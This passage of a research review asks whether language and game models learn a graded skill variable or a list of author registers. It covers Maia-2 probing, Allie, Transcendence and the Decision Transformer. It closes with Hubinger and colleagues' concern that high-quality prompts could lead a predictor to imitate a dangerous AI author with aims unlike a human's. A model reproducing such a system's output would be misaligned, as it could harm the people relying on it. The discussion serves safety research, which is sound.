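No one has shown that these results carry over to authors. If they do, millions of authors whose skill varies continuously should favour a continuous variable, while a few sharply separated sources should favour a stored list. A language model's training data contains both kinds of source.

In Cagnetta and Christensen's derivation, the accuracy of a list entry depends on how much training text came from that topic. If this also holds for sources of unequal size, a model should store a source only when the source supplies more words than the number of values needed to describe it. If that number is 1,000, a website with 50 million words is worth storing, but a person who posted 300 words is not. Gao and colleagues found that large sites supply much of the web text used for training, so a model could store an entry for each large site and use a continuous estimate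 for the individuals who write there. That would be the intermediate account, with one skill variable within each register.

More training data would not necessarily push such a model towards storing individuals. In the experiments, the number of tasks stays fixed as the data grows, so the network sees more of each task. A larger collection of web text mostly adds new authors, and the amount of text per author may hardly change. But large sites also grow, which should make the model's entries for them more accurate.

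A long list of closely spaced skill levels fits the training data barely better than a scale does, so the trade-off described by Wurgaft and colleagues would hardly favor storing it. The register-mixture account requires a short list of widely spaced levels. Training should produce one if the data contains only a few skill levels, or if the model merges many authors into a few groups. The experiments do not test such merging, because their tasks are scattered at random rather than clustered.

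There are several other reasons for caution:

- Ridge regression estimates eight separate weights. A network that learns it has learned a continuous solution but not a single variable, so these experiments say little about whether one competence variable serves every subject.
- The examples in a regression prompt directly show how the task works. An author's mistake is evidence of low skill only if the model can recognise it as a mistake.
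- Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, or how to measure the diversity of those tasks. It is just as unclear what would count as one author or one source.
- A language model might use different solutions in different domains. Chess games come from a great many players who all write in the same notation, which favours a scale. Official tax guidance comes from a few institutions, which favours a list.

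Labels could also affect the result. Text rarely carries a label for its author's skill, but usernames, web addresses and school grades give partial clues to its source. When Gibson and colleagues gave their network the true identity of each chain during training, the lower threshold rose about tenfold because the network learned the list sooner. Clues to the source may similarly make a language model more likely to store separate registers, even without labels for skill.

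Gibson and colleagues also found that the networks that had stored their chains summarised each sequence in a vector that indicated which chain had produced it. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain, the network's predictions followed the other chain. Steering with a vector, as in Karvonen's chess experiment, can therefore work on a stored list too.

### An experiment with synthetic authors

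None of these studies trained a network on authors of known skill while withholding some skill levels. Such an experiment would address the question more directly and could use networks just as small.

Each training document would contain a few hundred arithmetic problems answered by one synthetic author. The author would answer each problem correctly with a fixed probability and otherwise give a random wrong answer. All authors would use the same layout, so only the share of right answers would reveal their skill. In the simplest version, the authors' success rates would be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 80% or 90%, each equally common. No training author would have a success rate between 40% and 80%.

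After training, the researchers would first have to check that the network can do the arithmetic. They would then give it prompts of 200 answers and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer to the next problem. If 120 of the 200 answers are right, a network with a stored list should assign about 40%, because the evidence favours the 40% level over the 80% level by about 110 to 1. If 130 are right, the probability should jump to 80%. A network with a continuous estimate should assign about 60% in the first case and 65% in the second.

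This network would probably store the six levels as a list, because the list is short. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with increasing numbers of levels, packed into the same two ranges, and test each network at several points during training. If the networks began to fill the gap between the ranges once there were enough levels, they would have learned a smooth rule that goes beyond their data. If they filled it and later stopped, that would be the switch Wurgaft and colleagues describe.

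The same design could test whether a model groups authors into registers. The researchers could give the authors below the gap one layout and those above it another, then prompt the model with 200 answers, 120 of them right, in each layout. The model's predictions for the two prompts would be very different if it had learned two registers with fixed quality, and nearly the same if it estimated skill separately from style.

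Adding a second subject, such as spelling, would test whether the estimate is shared across subjects. Most training documents would cover only one subject and a few would cover both, with each author equally good at the two. The researchers would withhold every document in which a weak author attempts both subjects. They would then give the network a prompt full of wrong arithmetic and ask it to spell a word. If the network had learned one variable for both subjects, its spelling should get worse.

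## What changes inside a chess model when it is told to play at a lower rating

Chess players on sites such as Lichess have ratings, which makes them close to synthetic authors of known skill. Karvonen's model had to infer the players' skill from their moves. Other chess models receive the rating as an input, so researchers can hold the position fixed, change only the rating, and see what changes inside the network.

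### From nine networks to one

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, an early model of this kind. Maia predicts the move that a human of a given strength would make, including mistakes, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. It consists of nine separate networks, each trained on games by players near one rating, from 1100 to 1900. Maia is close to a hand-built version of the register-mixture account, since it stores chess knowledge separately for each of a small number of levels.

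The nine networks' predictions are often inconsistent across ratings. They may predict the right move at one rating, a terrible mistake at the next, and the right move again at the one after that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network, which has 23.3 million parameters, compared with about 92 million for the nine together. It predicted 53.3% of human moves correctly, while the best of the nine predicted 51.4%. It still reached 52.7% when restricted to the same source of games.

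Maia-2 takes as input the current position and the ratings of both players. It assigns each rating to one of 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and looks up a learned vector for that category. Tang and colleagues preferred categories to a single number because players' behaviour does not change in proportion to their rating, and because players of similar strength tend to make similar mistakes.

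A separate part of the network, the encoder, turns the board into eight tokens without using the ratings. Two transformer blocks then combine these tokens through attention. Each token has a query, which the model compares with a key from every token to set how much it draws on each one. The ratings enter only at this point, as an addition to every query:

q = q₀ + s

Here q₀ is the query computed from the position, and s is a vector computed from the two players' rating vectors. The attention on token *j* is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is that token's key and *d* is the dimension of the vectors. Adding s therefore multiplies the attention on token *j* by exp(s·kⱼ/√d), before the model rescales the eight values to sum to 1. If all eight tokens start with equal attention, and this factor is 2 for one token and 1 for the rest, that token's share rises from 12.5% to 22.2%. Changing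 the rating thus makes the model combine the same information about the board in different proportions. An output layer, the same for every rating, then converts the result into a probability for each move.

The single network behaves much more consistently. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability that Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the nine networks. This is a strict test, since a position fails if there is a single small dip. Maia-2's design does not specify that the category for 1200 lies between those for 1100 and 1300. Sharing one network probably encourages similar behaviour at every rating, but the model must have learned the order of the categories from the games.

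### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues considered two explanations for why Maia-2 plays worse at a low rating. The encoding hypothesis is that a low rating makes the model represent relevant facts, such as a knight being under attack, less reliably. The use hypothesis is that the model represents these facts equally well at every rating, but they influence its choice of move less at a low rating. Separate stores of knowledge for each level would fit the encoding hypothesis, and a single store for all levels would fit the use hypothesis.

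To separate the two, the team needed positions in which the rating clearly matters. They ran positions from Lichess through Maia-2 at all 11 ratings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position if the predicted move was inferior at low ratings, became the best move at some higher rating, and stayed the best at every rating above that. From the resulting 2.28 million positions, they kept the 1.15 million in which the move predicted at the lowest rating was a blunder, defined as a move that reduces the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

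The team chose only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest, which makes the effect of the rating look unusually large. Across ordinary positions, Tang and colleagues found that varying the player's own rating changed the predicted move at most 22% of the time.

### Reading chess concepts from the model

Jiao and colleagues defined 172 yes-or-no concepts that a simple program can check on any board. Of these, 128 concern a single square, such as whether an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The others cover danger to the king or queen, forks (one piece attacking two more valuable ones), pins, and structural features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the chosen positions, the moves at low ratings failed to deal with at least one concept present on the board that the moves at high ratings dealt with correctly.

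The team trained a linear probe for each concept at each rating, after each of the two transformer blocks. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right about 96% of the time on new positions. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points, although the quality of the moves varied greatly.

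Each probe was trained on activations at only one rating, so this test could not show whether the model stores the same facts in the same form at every rating. The team therefore applied every probe to the activations at the other ten ratings. Average accuracy fell by about 0.4 points. The loss grew smoothly with the distance between the ratings, and even probes trained at the highest rating were right about 93% of the time at the lowest. Maia-2 thus represents these concepts in almost the same form at every rating.

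This is strong evidence against the encoding hypothesis for these 172 concepts, but the architecture makes the result less surprising. The encoder processes the board before the ratings enter, and each transformer block adds its output to the tokens instead of replacing them. Anything the encoder computes about the board can therefore reach the end of the network almost unchanged.

Knowledge that requires more judgement may behave differently. Tang and colleagues had also trained probes on Maia-2. Their probes for simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the enemy queen, worked about equally well at every rating, but their probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position worked better at high ratings than at low ones. A low rating may therefore degrade the model's assessment of which side is better while leaving its record of simple facts intact. Jiao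 and colleagues tested only concepts about the current board, and they note that planning several moves ahead still needs to be tested separately.

### Recovering the better move

If the model retains the relevant facts when told to play at a low rating, a small change near the end of the network might be enough to recover the better move. Jiao and colleagues tested this by retraining only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2% of the model's parameters. They froze everything before it, so the new layer received exactly the same information as the original.

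They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move dealt with the concept and the move at the lowest rating did not. They trained each layer at all 11 ratings, always with the best move as the correct answer. They then measured how often the model chose the best move in new positions of the same kind.

They also tried steering the model. To do this, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. For each concept, they found the features that best indicated its presence and amplified up to 20 of them. As a control, they amplified random features.

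| Rating given to Maia-2 | No change | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer removed most of the difference between ratings. It also improved the moves that were not the best. At ratings where the original model had chosen the wrong move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. An output layer can only reweight what it receives, so even at the lowest rating the model's activations contained enough information to identify the best move in most of these positions.

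The training data for the retrained layers included activations from low ratings, so the layers might have learned special corrections for them. To check this, the team trained another set of output layers only on activations from the highest rating. With these, the model still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. The activations at different ratings must be similar enough for one output layer to work on all of them.

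Steering recovered less, but amplifying random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features the team amplified. Steering changed the accuracy of the concept probes by less than one percentage point on average. It therefore seems to have given the concepts more influence on the move without making the model represent them much more clearly.

### One general control or many specific ones

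These results are evidence against a model keeping a separate store of knowledge for each skill level. They do not refute the register-mixture account as a whole, which requires only that each register have a fixed quality. Several registers could use the same knowledge in different ways. Maia-2, for example, has a list of 11 levels and one shared representation of the board.

The graded-competence account needs both shared knowledge and one variable that improves performance generally. Jiao and colleagues found no single adjustment to the output layer that made the model play better in general. When they applied a retrained layer for one concept to positions that depended on other concepts, the modified model did worse on average than the unmodified one in every rating band from 1200 upwards.

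However, this failure may be due more to the training than to the model. For example, one concept was a poorly defended enemy piece on e5. In every training position for this concept, the best move dealt with that piece, usually by capturing it. A new output layer could do well by favouring captures on e5, but this would work badly in most other positions. The researchers also chose which features to amplify according to the concept involved. In both experiments, they gave the model a strong hint about which fact mattered, and weak human players often lack this information.

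Maia-2's rating input is already a general control for skill. Raising it from the lowest category to the highest corrects the move in every selected position, whatever the concept. Karvonen's skill vector also improved play in general. So a chess model can have a general control for skill, even if researchers can imitate its effects one concept at a time.

It is less clear whether this control works as a scale or a list. Probe accuracy falls smoothly between distant ratings, which suggests a scale, because we would not expect 11 unrelated levels to change the activations in order. But a list of closely spaced levels, ordered by quality, would produce the same pattern. Examining the 11 rating vectors could help distinguish the two. If the model had learned a scale, the changes these vectors make to its attention should lie roughly along a line or smooth curve, and a vector halfway between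 those for 1200 and 1400 should produce play of about 1300 strength.

There are several reasons not to apply these findings directly to language models:

- The researchers give Maia-2 the rating. The experiments therefore concern what a model does with an estimate of skill, not how it forms one from a text. Maia-2 also always receives exactly one category for each player, so it never has to divide its weight between several, as the register-mixture account supposes that a language model does.
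- The design forces every rating to share the same encoder and the same output layer. A large language model is also a single network, but it has far more room to store separate knowledge for separate kinds of text.
- The team selected positions in which the predicted move improved once and stayed improved. They excluded positions in which it switched back and forth as the rating rose, and these are the positions most likely to reveal unrelated levels.

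Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, or that a changed use of knowledge is the only reason Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings. The coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested also had knowledge that did not affect their output, but the cause could be different.

### Other game models that take a rating

Some newer models treat the rating as a position on a scale. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess model called Allie, which has 355 million parameters. They trained it on 91 million games. Allie learns one vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000. The vector for any other rating *k* is a mixture of the two:

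eₖ = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A player rated 1750 gets an equal mixture of the weak and strong vectors, and one rated 2500 gets 20% of the weak vector and 80% of the strong one. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because few games exist at any exact rating, and because separate vectors for each rating would not encode that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. *Chessformer* (2026) uses the same method with end points of 0 and 5000.

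The designers built this scale into the model, so its success does not show that a network would learn one on its own. But Allie's results show that a model can be given a high rating as input and still be unable to play at that level. Zhang and colleagues had it play people on Lichess, setting its rating to match each opponent's. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. When they let Allie search through possible continuations before moving, with more search in positions where people usually think longer, its performance against the stronger group rose to 2528. The rating input evidently specified the right level, but the network needed search to reach it.

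A chess model that takes its rating from ordinary text is closer to a language model. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) connected a text encoder to a strong, frozen chess network so that a written prompt could set the players' ratings and the opening. They then varied the rating in the prompt from 0 to 3400 and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely moves in several positions.

These probabilities changed mostly smoothly, with some local fluctuations. Siu and Istead concluded that the model had learned "a continuous notion of player strength" rather than separate behaviour for each rating. But the two-register model, which mixes one weak and one strong level in changing proportions, would produce equally smooth changes.

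What the model learned about skill did not extend far below its training data, which contained no ratings below 600. At very low ratings, its moves became partly stronger again. If it had learned a scale that continued beyond the data, it should have played even worse at 200 than at 600, and if it had learned a list of levels, its play might have stayed at the weakest one. Siu and Istead think the frozen network, which plays very well by default, had more influence at these ratings because the training data included so few weak players.

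Siu and Istead also measured how much the prompt changed each layer of the frozen network. The changes were small in most layers but much larger in the last layer and in the part that selects the move. This fits the use hypothesis, since the prompt barely changed most of the processing of the board. But freezing the original network had already protected its knowledge, as the shared encoder does in Maia-2.

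For the game of Go, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network that gives every move a single strength score. The training data consisted of 495,000 games from players in 11 rank groups. The network learned to give higher average scores to moves by higher-ranked players. If the average scores of two groups are β₁ and β₂, the model's probability that the first group is the stronger one is

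e^β₁ / (e^β₁ + e^β₂)

For example, a difference of 1 in the scores corresponds to a probability of 73%. To estimate an unknown player's rank, the team compared the average score of the player's moves with the averages for known ranks. The estimate was right more than 80% of the time with 15 games, whereas an earlier method was right 49% of the time with 100 games. Chen, Shih and Wu report that the method still predicts ranks accurately when trained on limited rank data. One number per move therefore captures much of what distinguishes strong Go players from weak ones. However, the designers required the network to use a single number, so the result doesn't show that a network would do so without that requirement.

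The Go program KataGo has a network that predicts human moves at different ranks. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, users can also set it to imitate professional games from a particular year. The network treats period separately from rank, much as the graded-competence account separates style from competence, but here too the designers built in the separation. The page suggests using the network to estimate players' ranks, but it reports no test on ranks withheld from training.

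Even in chess, a single rating may not fully describe a player's skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* noted that the rating scale works well in practice, but that better models might reveal differences between players with the same rating. One player might be strong in openings and another in endgames. A model with a single rating input has to average over such players unless it can distinguish them by their moves.

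Withholding a range of skill levels, as in the experiment with synthetic authors, would test these models more directly. Researchers could train a model like Allie without any games by players rated between 1500 and 1700, then have it predict those players' moves. The mixing formula would still supply a vector for 1600. If the model predicted the moves about as well as one trained on the missing games, that would suggest it had learned a smooth rule. Its predictions for 1600 should also be better than the average of its predictions for 1500 and 1700, because a model that stored those two levels separately, with no scale between them, could still produce that average.

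## Whether a predictor can be made to exceed its best authors

A model can fill a gap between two familiar levels of skill more easily than it can exceed the highest one. There are several ways a model could outperform every author in its training data without using a competence variable, so outperforming them would not by itself show that the model represents competence as one graded variable.

### The ceiling on imitation

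Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat the best of the authors it imitates. They assumed that *k* authors all answer the same range of questions, and that each answer in the training data comes from an author picked at random, with equal chances. Given unlimited data, a predictor that minimises its training loss reproduces the average of the authors' probabilities. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, this is

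f(y | x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

A reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on a question is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers, each multiplied by its probability. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the authors' probabilities also averages their expected rewards:

R(f) = (1/k) × Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

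If a predictor's accuracy is the average of its authors' accuracies, it cannot exceed that of the best author. For example, if three equally weighted authors are right 50%, 60% and 90% of the time, the predictor is right about 67% of the time.

The argument works for any fixed weights, not only equal ones. A prompt that shifts weight towards the best author can bring the model close to 90%, but not past it. The register-mixture account predicts the same limit for a language model, with registers in place of authors.

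The proof assumes that the model samples its answers at a temperature of 1 and that each author has the same weight on every question. If either assumption fails, the model can beat its best author.

### Low temperature and scattered errors

Suppose every author has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and a 10% chance of giving each of four wrong answers. A model that samples from these probabilities scores 60% on average. A model that always gives the most probable answer scores 100%, because the right answer is the most probable one on every question.

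Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the authors, although the right answer needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. They also proved that a model can outperform a single author who usually gives the best answer but sometimes gives a random one, so several authors aren't necessary.

The table below gives the model's score at different temperatures for three patterns of answers.

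| Answers in the training data | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 30% right, seven wrong answers at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| 40% right, one wrong answer at 60% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 0% |

In the last row, most authors share a misconception, and lowering the temperature makes the model worse. The method removes only errors on which authors disagree.

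To test the theory, the team trained three chess models, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Like Karvonen's larger model, each had 50 million parameters and learned to predict games written as text, with no ratings included. The team then estimated each model's own rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The models exceeded the highest ratings in their training data only at low temperatures, as expected from the proof.

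The gain came from a small number of positions. The team took games that the weakest model had played at the lowest temperature and compared its moves with those it would have drawn at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It still played far from perfectly, but made fewer of the occasional blunders that decide games between weak players.

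The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data was not diverse enough. A vote can remove random mistakes, and these may be most of what separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500. But players rated 1500 probably miss many of the same things, so a vote among them may not produce play at the level of 2000.

There is some support for this. In positions that occurred often, players' moves varied less as the maximum rating rose. In a separate simulation with five imperfect teachers, the model beat the best teacher when the teachers differed widely and the temperature was low. But the chess measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique. Moves also vary less when players agree on a good one, so less variety does not show that the stronger players shared their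 mistakes.

The size of the network may be another reason. Karvonen's model, which was the same size, learned from games with an average rating of 1690 and could not reach that level. If a network with 50 million parameters cannot play much better than 1500, the two models with lower rating limits had room to exceed them, but the third did not, however diverse its data. Training larger networks on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

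Neither explanation involves a competence variable. ChessFormer did not need to represent a 1500-rated player to play like one. A mixture of registers can gain in the same way, since two registers that are right 90% and 30% of the time can together score 100% if their errors are scattered. An experiment at low temperature, such as the Codex test at 0.2, therefore cannot show that a prompt has elicited a level of skill beyond that in the data. Lower temperatures also improved reading-test scores for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

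### Choosing the right author for each subject

A model can also beat its best author if different authors are good at different things. Suppose one author is right 90% of the time in law and 30% in chemistry, and another has the opposite strengths. On an exam with equal numbers of questions in the two subjects, each author scores 60%, and so does a model that gives them equal weight in both subjects. A model that follows the first author on law and the second on chemistry scores 90%, even at a temperature of 1.

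Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. A predictor will learn to select if authors write more often about subjects they know. In the example, if the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the chemist wrote 80% of the chemical text, the model would score

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

For two authors *a* and *b*, the team proved that a model can beat both only if

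E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

E is the average over the test questions, rₐ(x) is author *a*'s expected reward on question *x*, and g(a | x) is the probability that author *a* wrote a given text on that question. So the better author on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. In the example, the value is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in both subjects.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time in both subjects, the chemist 30% in both, and the lawyer wrote 80% of all the text, the value would again be 0.36, but the model would score 78%, below the lawyer's 90%.

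Abreu and colleagues tested selection with a large set of facts about fictional people and places, divided into 5,000 areas. Each artificial author knew some areas better than others and held false beliefs elsewhere. The team made these authors write less about areas they knew poorly, and varied how strict this limit was. They then trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on the resulting paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

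With enough authors, the model was almost always right, even when each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better when the authors kept more strictly to what they knew. But the team appears to have drawn each author's false beliefs separately and always taken the model's most probable answer, so canceling out scattered errors may also have raised accuracy. In a similar experiment without specialists, this effect alone produced more than 80% accuracy from 100 authors who each knew only 20% of the facts. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to what a single author knew.

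Selection raises the limit on the model's performance but does not remove it. On any one question, the model's probabilities are still an average over authors, so at a temperature of 1 it cannot do better than the best author for that question. The register-mixture account explains selection easily, but a model with a separate graded skill for each subject could also select.

### Combining what different authors know

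The third kind in the taxonomy, skill generalisation, concerns questions that no single author could answer. One author might know which company employs Anna, and another might know which town that company is based in. Neither could say where Anna's employer is based, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on paragraphs by authors who each knew one area. They also included up to 80,000 combined facts whose two parts came from the same area, so that the model could learn the form of the questions. The test questions needed facts from two different areas, and no single author knew both.

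The model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as giving the most common answer of the right type. More varied wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, but more varied wording of the combined facts made no difference. The model knew almost all the single facts, so nearly all its errors came from failing to combine them.

When the team trained the model to write down the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because the model can then answer two questions in turn, and some author could have answered each one.

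This result is closer to exceeding the authors, because the right answers never appeared in the data. But a model could produce it without a variable for competence. The authors in this experiment wrote no false statements, so the model had no range of skill to learn from. It answered new questions because it had learned more facts than any one author knew.

### Asking for more than the data contains

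Unlike these models, the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to act from recorded behaviour, is given a particular level of performance to aim for. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained it on sequences from video games and simulated robots. Each step in a sequence contains the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The network learns to predict the action from everything before it.

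To use the trained network, the researchers set the total reward they want it to achieve. After each action the network chooses, they subtract any reward earned from that total, and the network chooses again. They compare the desired total to a prompt that selects a skill. The total is a graded measure of competence that the designers supply from outside, like the rating given to Maia-2.

Within the range of the training data, achieved totals rose with requested ones in every task, and matched them almost perfectly in the game Pong and for two simulated walking robots. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers also requested scores higher than any in the training data, and they concluded that the network can sometimes extrapolate.

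Of these results, this is the closest to a model moving up a scale past its best example, but it is a small one. It comes from a curve comparing the scores a network achieved in one game with the scores requested of it. The network scored only 2.5 in that game, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. When the best recorded play is so weak, a network may need little new skill to exceed it.

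In other tasks, asking for a high total worked much like picking out the best part of the data. In one, a simulated agent had to collect a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. After training on 10,000 runs of random behaviour, the network succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked to succeed, compared with 3.1% for random behaviour. But a network that imitated only the successful runs succeeded 95.1% of the time, so the request probably did little more than select those runs.

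When data was scarce, asking the Decision Transformer for strong play did more than select the best examples in its data. In the game Breakout, it scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for a network that imitated only the best tenth of the data and 138.9 for one that imitated all of it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the Decision Transformer learned from weaker play even when they asked for strong play. This suggests that it shares knowledge between skill levels, as Maia-2 does, but not that its scale of skill extends beyond the data.

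### Why such requests often fail

Later work explains why asking for more is unreliable. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, separate the ability to combine familiar actions in a new order from the ability to choose an action that is better than any in the data. They tested the latter in an environment with a single situation, where the reward for an action *a* is

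r(a) = 1 − a²

The best action is 0, which earns a reward of 1. The training data excluded every action between −0.5 and 0.5, so the best reward in it was about 0.75. The Decision Transformer had limited ability to go beyond the actions in the data, and using another network to set the requested reward did not solve the problem.

The data contained a pattern that leads to the best action. The size of an action is the square root of 1 − r, where r is the reward, so it is 0.9 for a reward of 0.19, 0.5 for a reward of 0.75 and 0 for a reward of 1. A network that had learned this rule could have used it to find the best action. But training only required the network to predict the recorded actions, and many rules give the same actions within the range of the data but different ones outside it.

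Methods that also learned to estimate the reward of each action did choose better actions than any in the data. Lin and colleagues' own method starts from the action that the Decision Transformer suggests and repeatedly moves it in the direction in which the estimated reward rises:

a_new = a + η × (slope of the estimated reward at a)

The constant η sets the size of each step. If the estimate is accurate, the slope at *a* is −2a. With η at 0.1, one step changes an action of 0.6 to 0.48 and raises its reward from 0.64 to 0.77, which is higher than any reward in the data. This method searches for a good action instead of predicting what someone good would have done, as imitation does.

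Combining familiar actions can also fail. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied methods that, like the Decision Transformer, predict actions from a desired total reward. They proved that every such method that uses only the current situation falls well short of the best possible total in at least one environment, even though the data includes every action in every situation. They also proved that a Decision Transformer with a longer memory can fail in this way.

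A game with two stages, each worth one point, shows the difficulty. The data contains two runs, one that wins only the first stage and one that wins only the second.

| Run | Points still to come at stage 1 | Action at stage 1 | Points still to come at stage 2 | Action at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | Good | 0 | Bad |
| Second | 1 | Bad | 1 | Good |

The best possible total is 2 points. At the first stage, a request for 2 points matches nothing in the data, while a request for 1 point matches the good action and the bad action equally well. Estimating the value of each action separately would show that the two good actions can be combined.

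Zhou and colleagues found that methods based on a desired total do well when the data includes expert runs. Without expert runs, they recommend training a second network to simulate the environment, generating new runs with it, and learning from the best of those. This supplies the missing examples, so the method no longer has to extrapolate.

These networks receive the desired level as an exact number on a scale their designers chose. If even they often fail to go beyond their data, a language model that has to infer the level from text will probably do no better. UniMaia had a similar problem at the low end of the scale, where requests for ratings below those in its data made its moves partly stronger again.

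### Prompts for slightly superhuman work

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, make the best-developed case that careful prompting could take a language model somewhat beyond human performance. They apply the term "slightly superhuman" to individual tasks, such as producing the results of a long research project. They do not assume a scale of competence. In their view, a capable model predicts the world that produces text, including the author's surroundings as well as the author. One alternative they list, a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans, is closer to the register-mixture account.

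If a model predicts the world, a prompt can change an author's circumstances as well as the author. For example, a user might describe a researcher starting a project and then ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have discovered in that year. The report might exceed anything in the training data because the imagined researcher had more time, better colleagues or later knowledge, even though their skill is unchanged.

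When Hubinger and colleagues published this picture on an online forum, a reader asked them why we should expect a model to infer hidden causes from text. One of them replied that this was a way to think about how a predictor might work, not a claim about its mechanism. The argument is therefore about what an ideal predictor would output, and a real model may lack the knowledge or the computing steps to produce a year's research.

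Hubinger and colleagues also point out that if nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a model that predicts present-day text will predict that nobody does it, even if the model itself could. A prompt that announces the work of a "superhuman researcher" has this problem. No such researcher wrote any of the training text, and in ordinary writing the phrase would mostly introduce science fiction, jokes or advertising, so a good predictor would continue with one of those.

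Hubinger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5, an early assistant model, on the problem of aligning AI, or making AI systems behave as people intend. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, its text claimed to give a full solution. They note that nobody can tell whether this was the best the model could produce. The new title changed what the text claimed, but there is no sign that it improved the research.

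Future researchers will know more, so asking for text from the future might avoid the limit if the model actually predicted that text. The team's best guess was that models of the time instead imitated present-day text that claims to come from the future. One model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. The team also withdrew an example in which a future date had seemed to improve an answer, because further tests did not clearly confirm the effect.

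They suggest training models on text in date order, or labelling each text with its date and web address, so that a future date on a reliable website becomes a believable prompt. For problems such as fiction, they recommend adding more evidence, such as expert reviews and news reports about the work. This might help with work that is merely rare, but they acknowledge that a very unlikely collection of evidence may also lead the model to treat the prompt as artificial.

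### When the best explanation is an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues are more worried that a prompt suggesting extraordinary quality will lead a good predictor to infer an AI author and imitate it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players. By 2022, a computer was the obvious explanation for a sufficiently strong game. As AI systems improve, the same will become true of other kinds of work.

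The formula for the posterior shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that AI systems write 1% of all research papers, and that one AI paper in 1,000 reaches a certain standard, compared with one human paper in a million. The odds that a paper of this standard has an AI author are then

(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 10 to 1

The inference changes the kind of author the model predicts as well as the level of skill. An AI author may have different aims from a human one, and Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model could predict the output of a dangerous system. This could happen even if no such system appears in the training data, as long as the model assigns some probability to one. They suggest prompts that make advanced AI less likely, such as a description of a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories.

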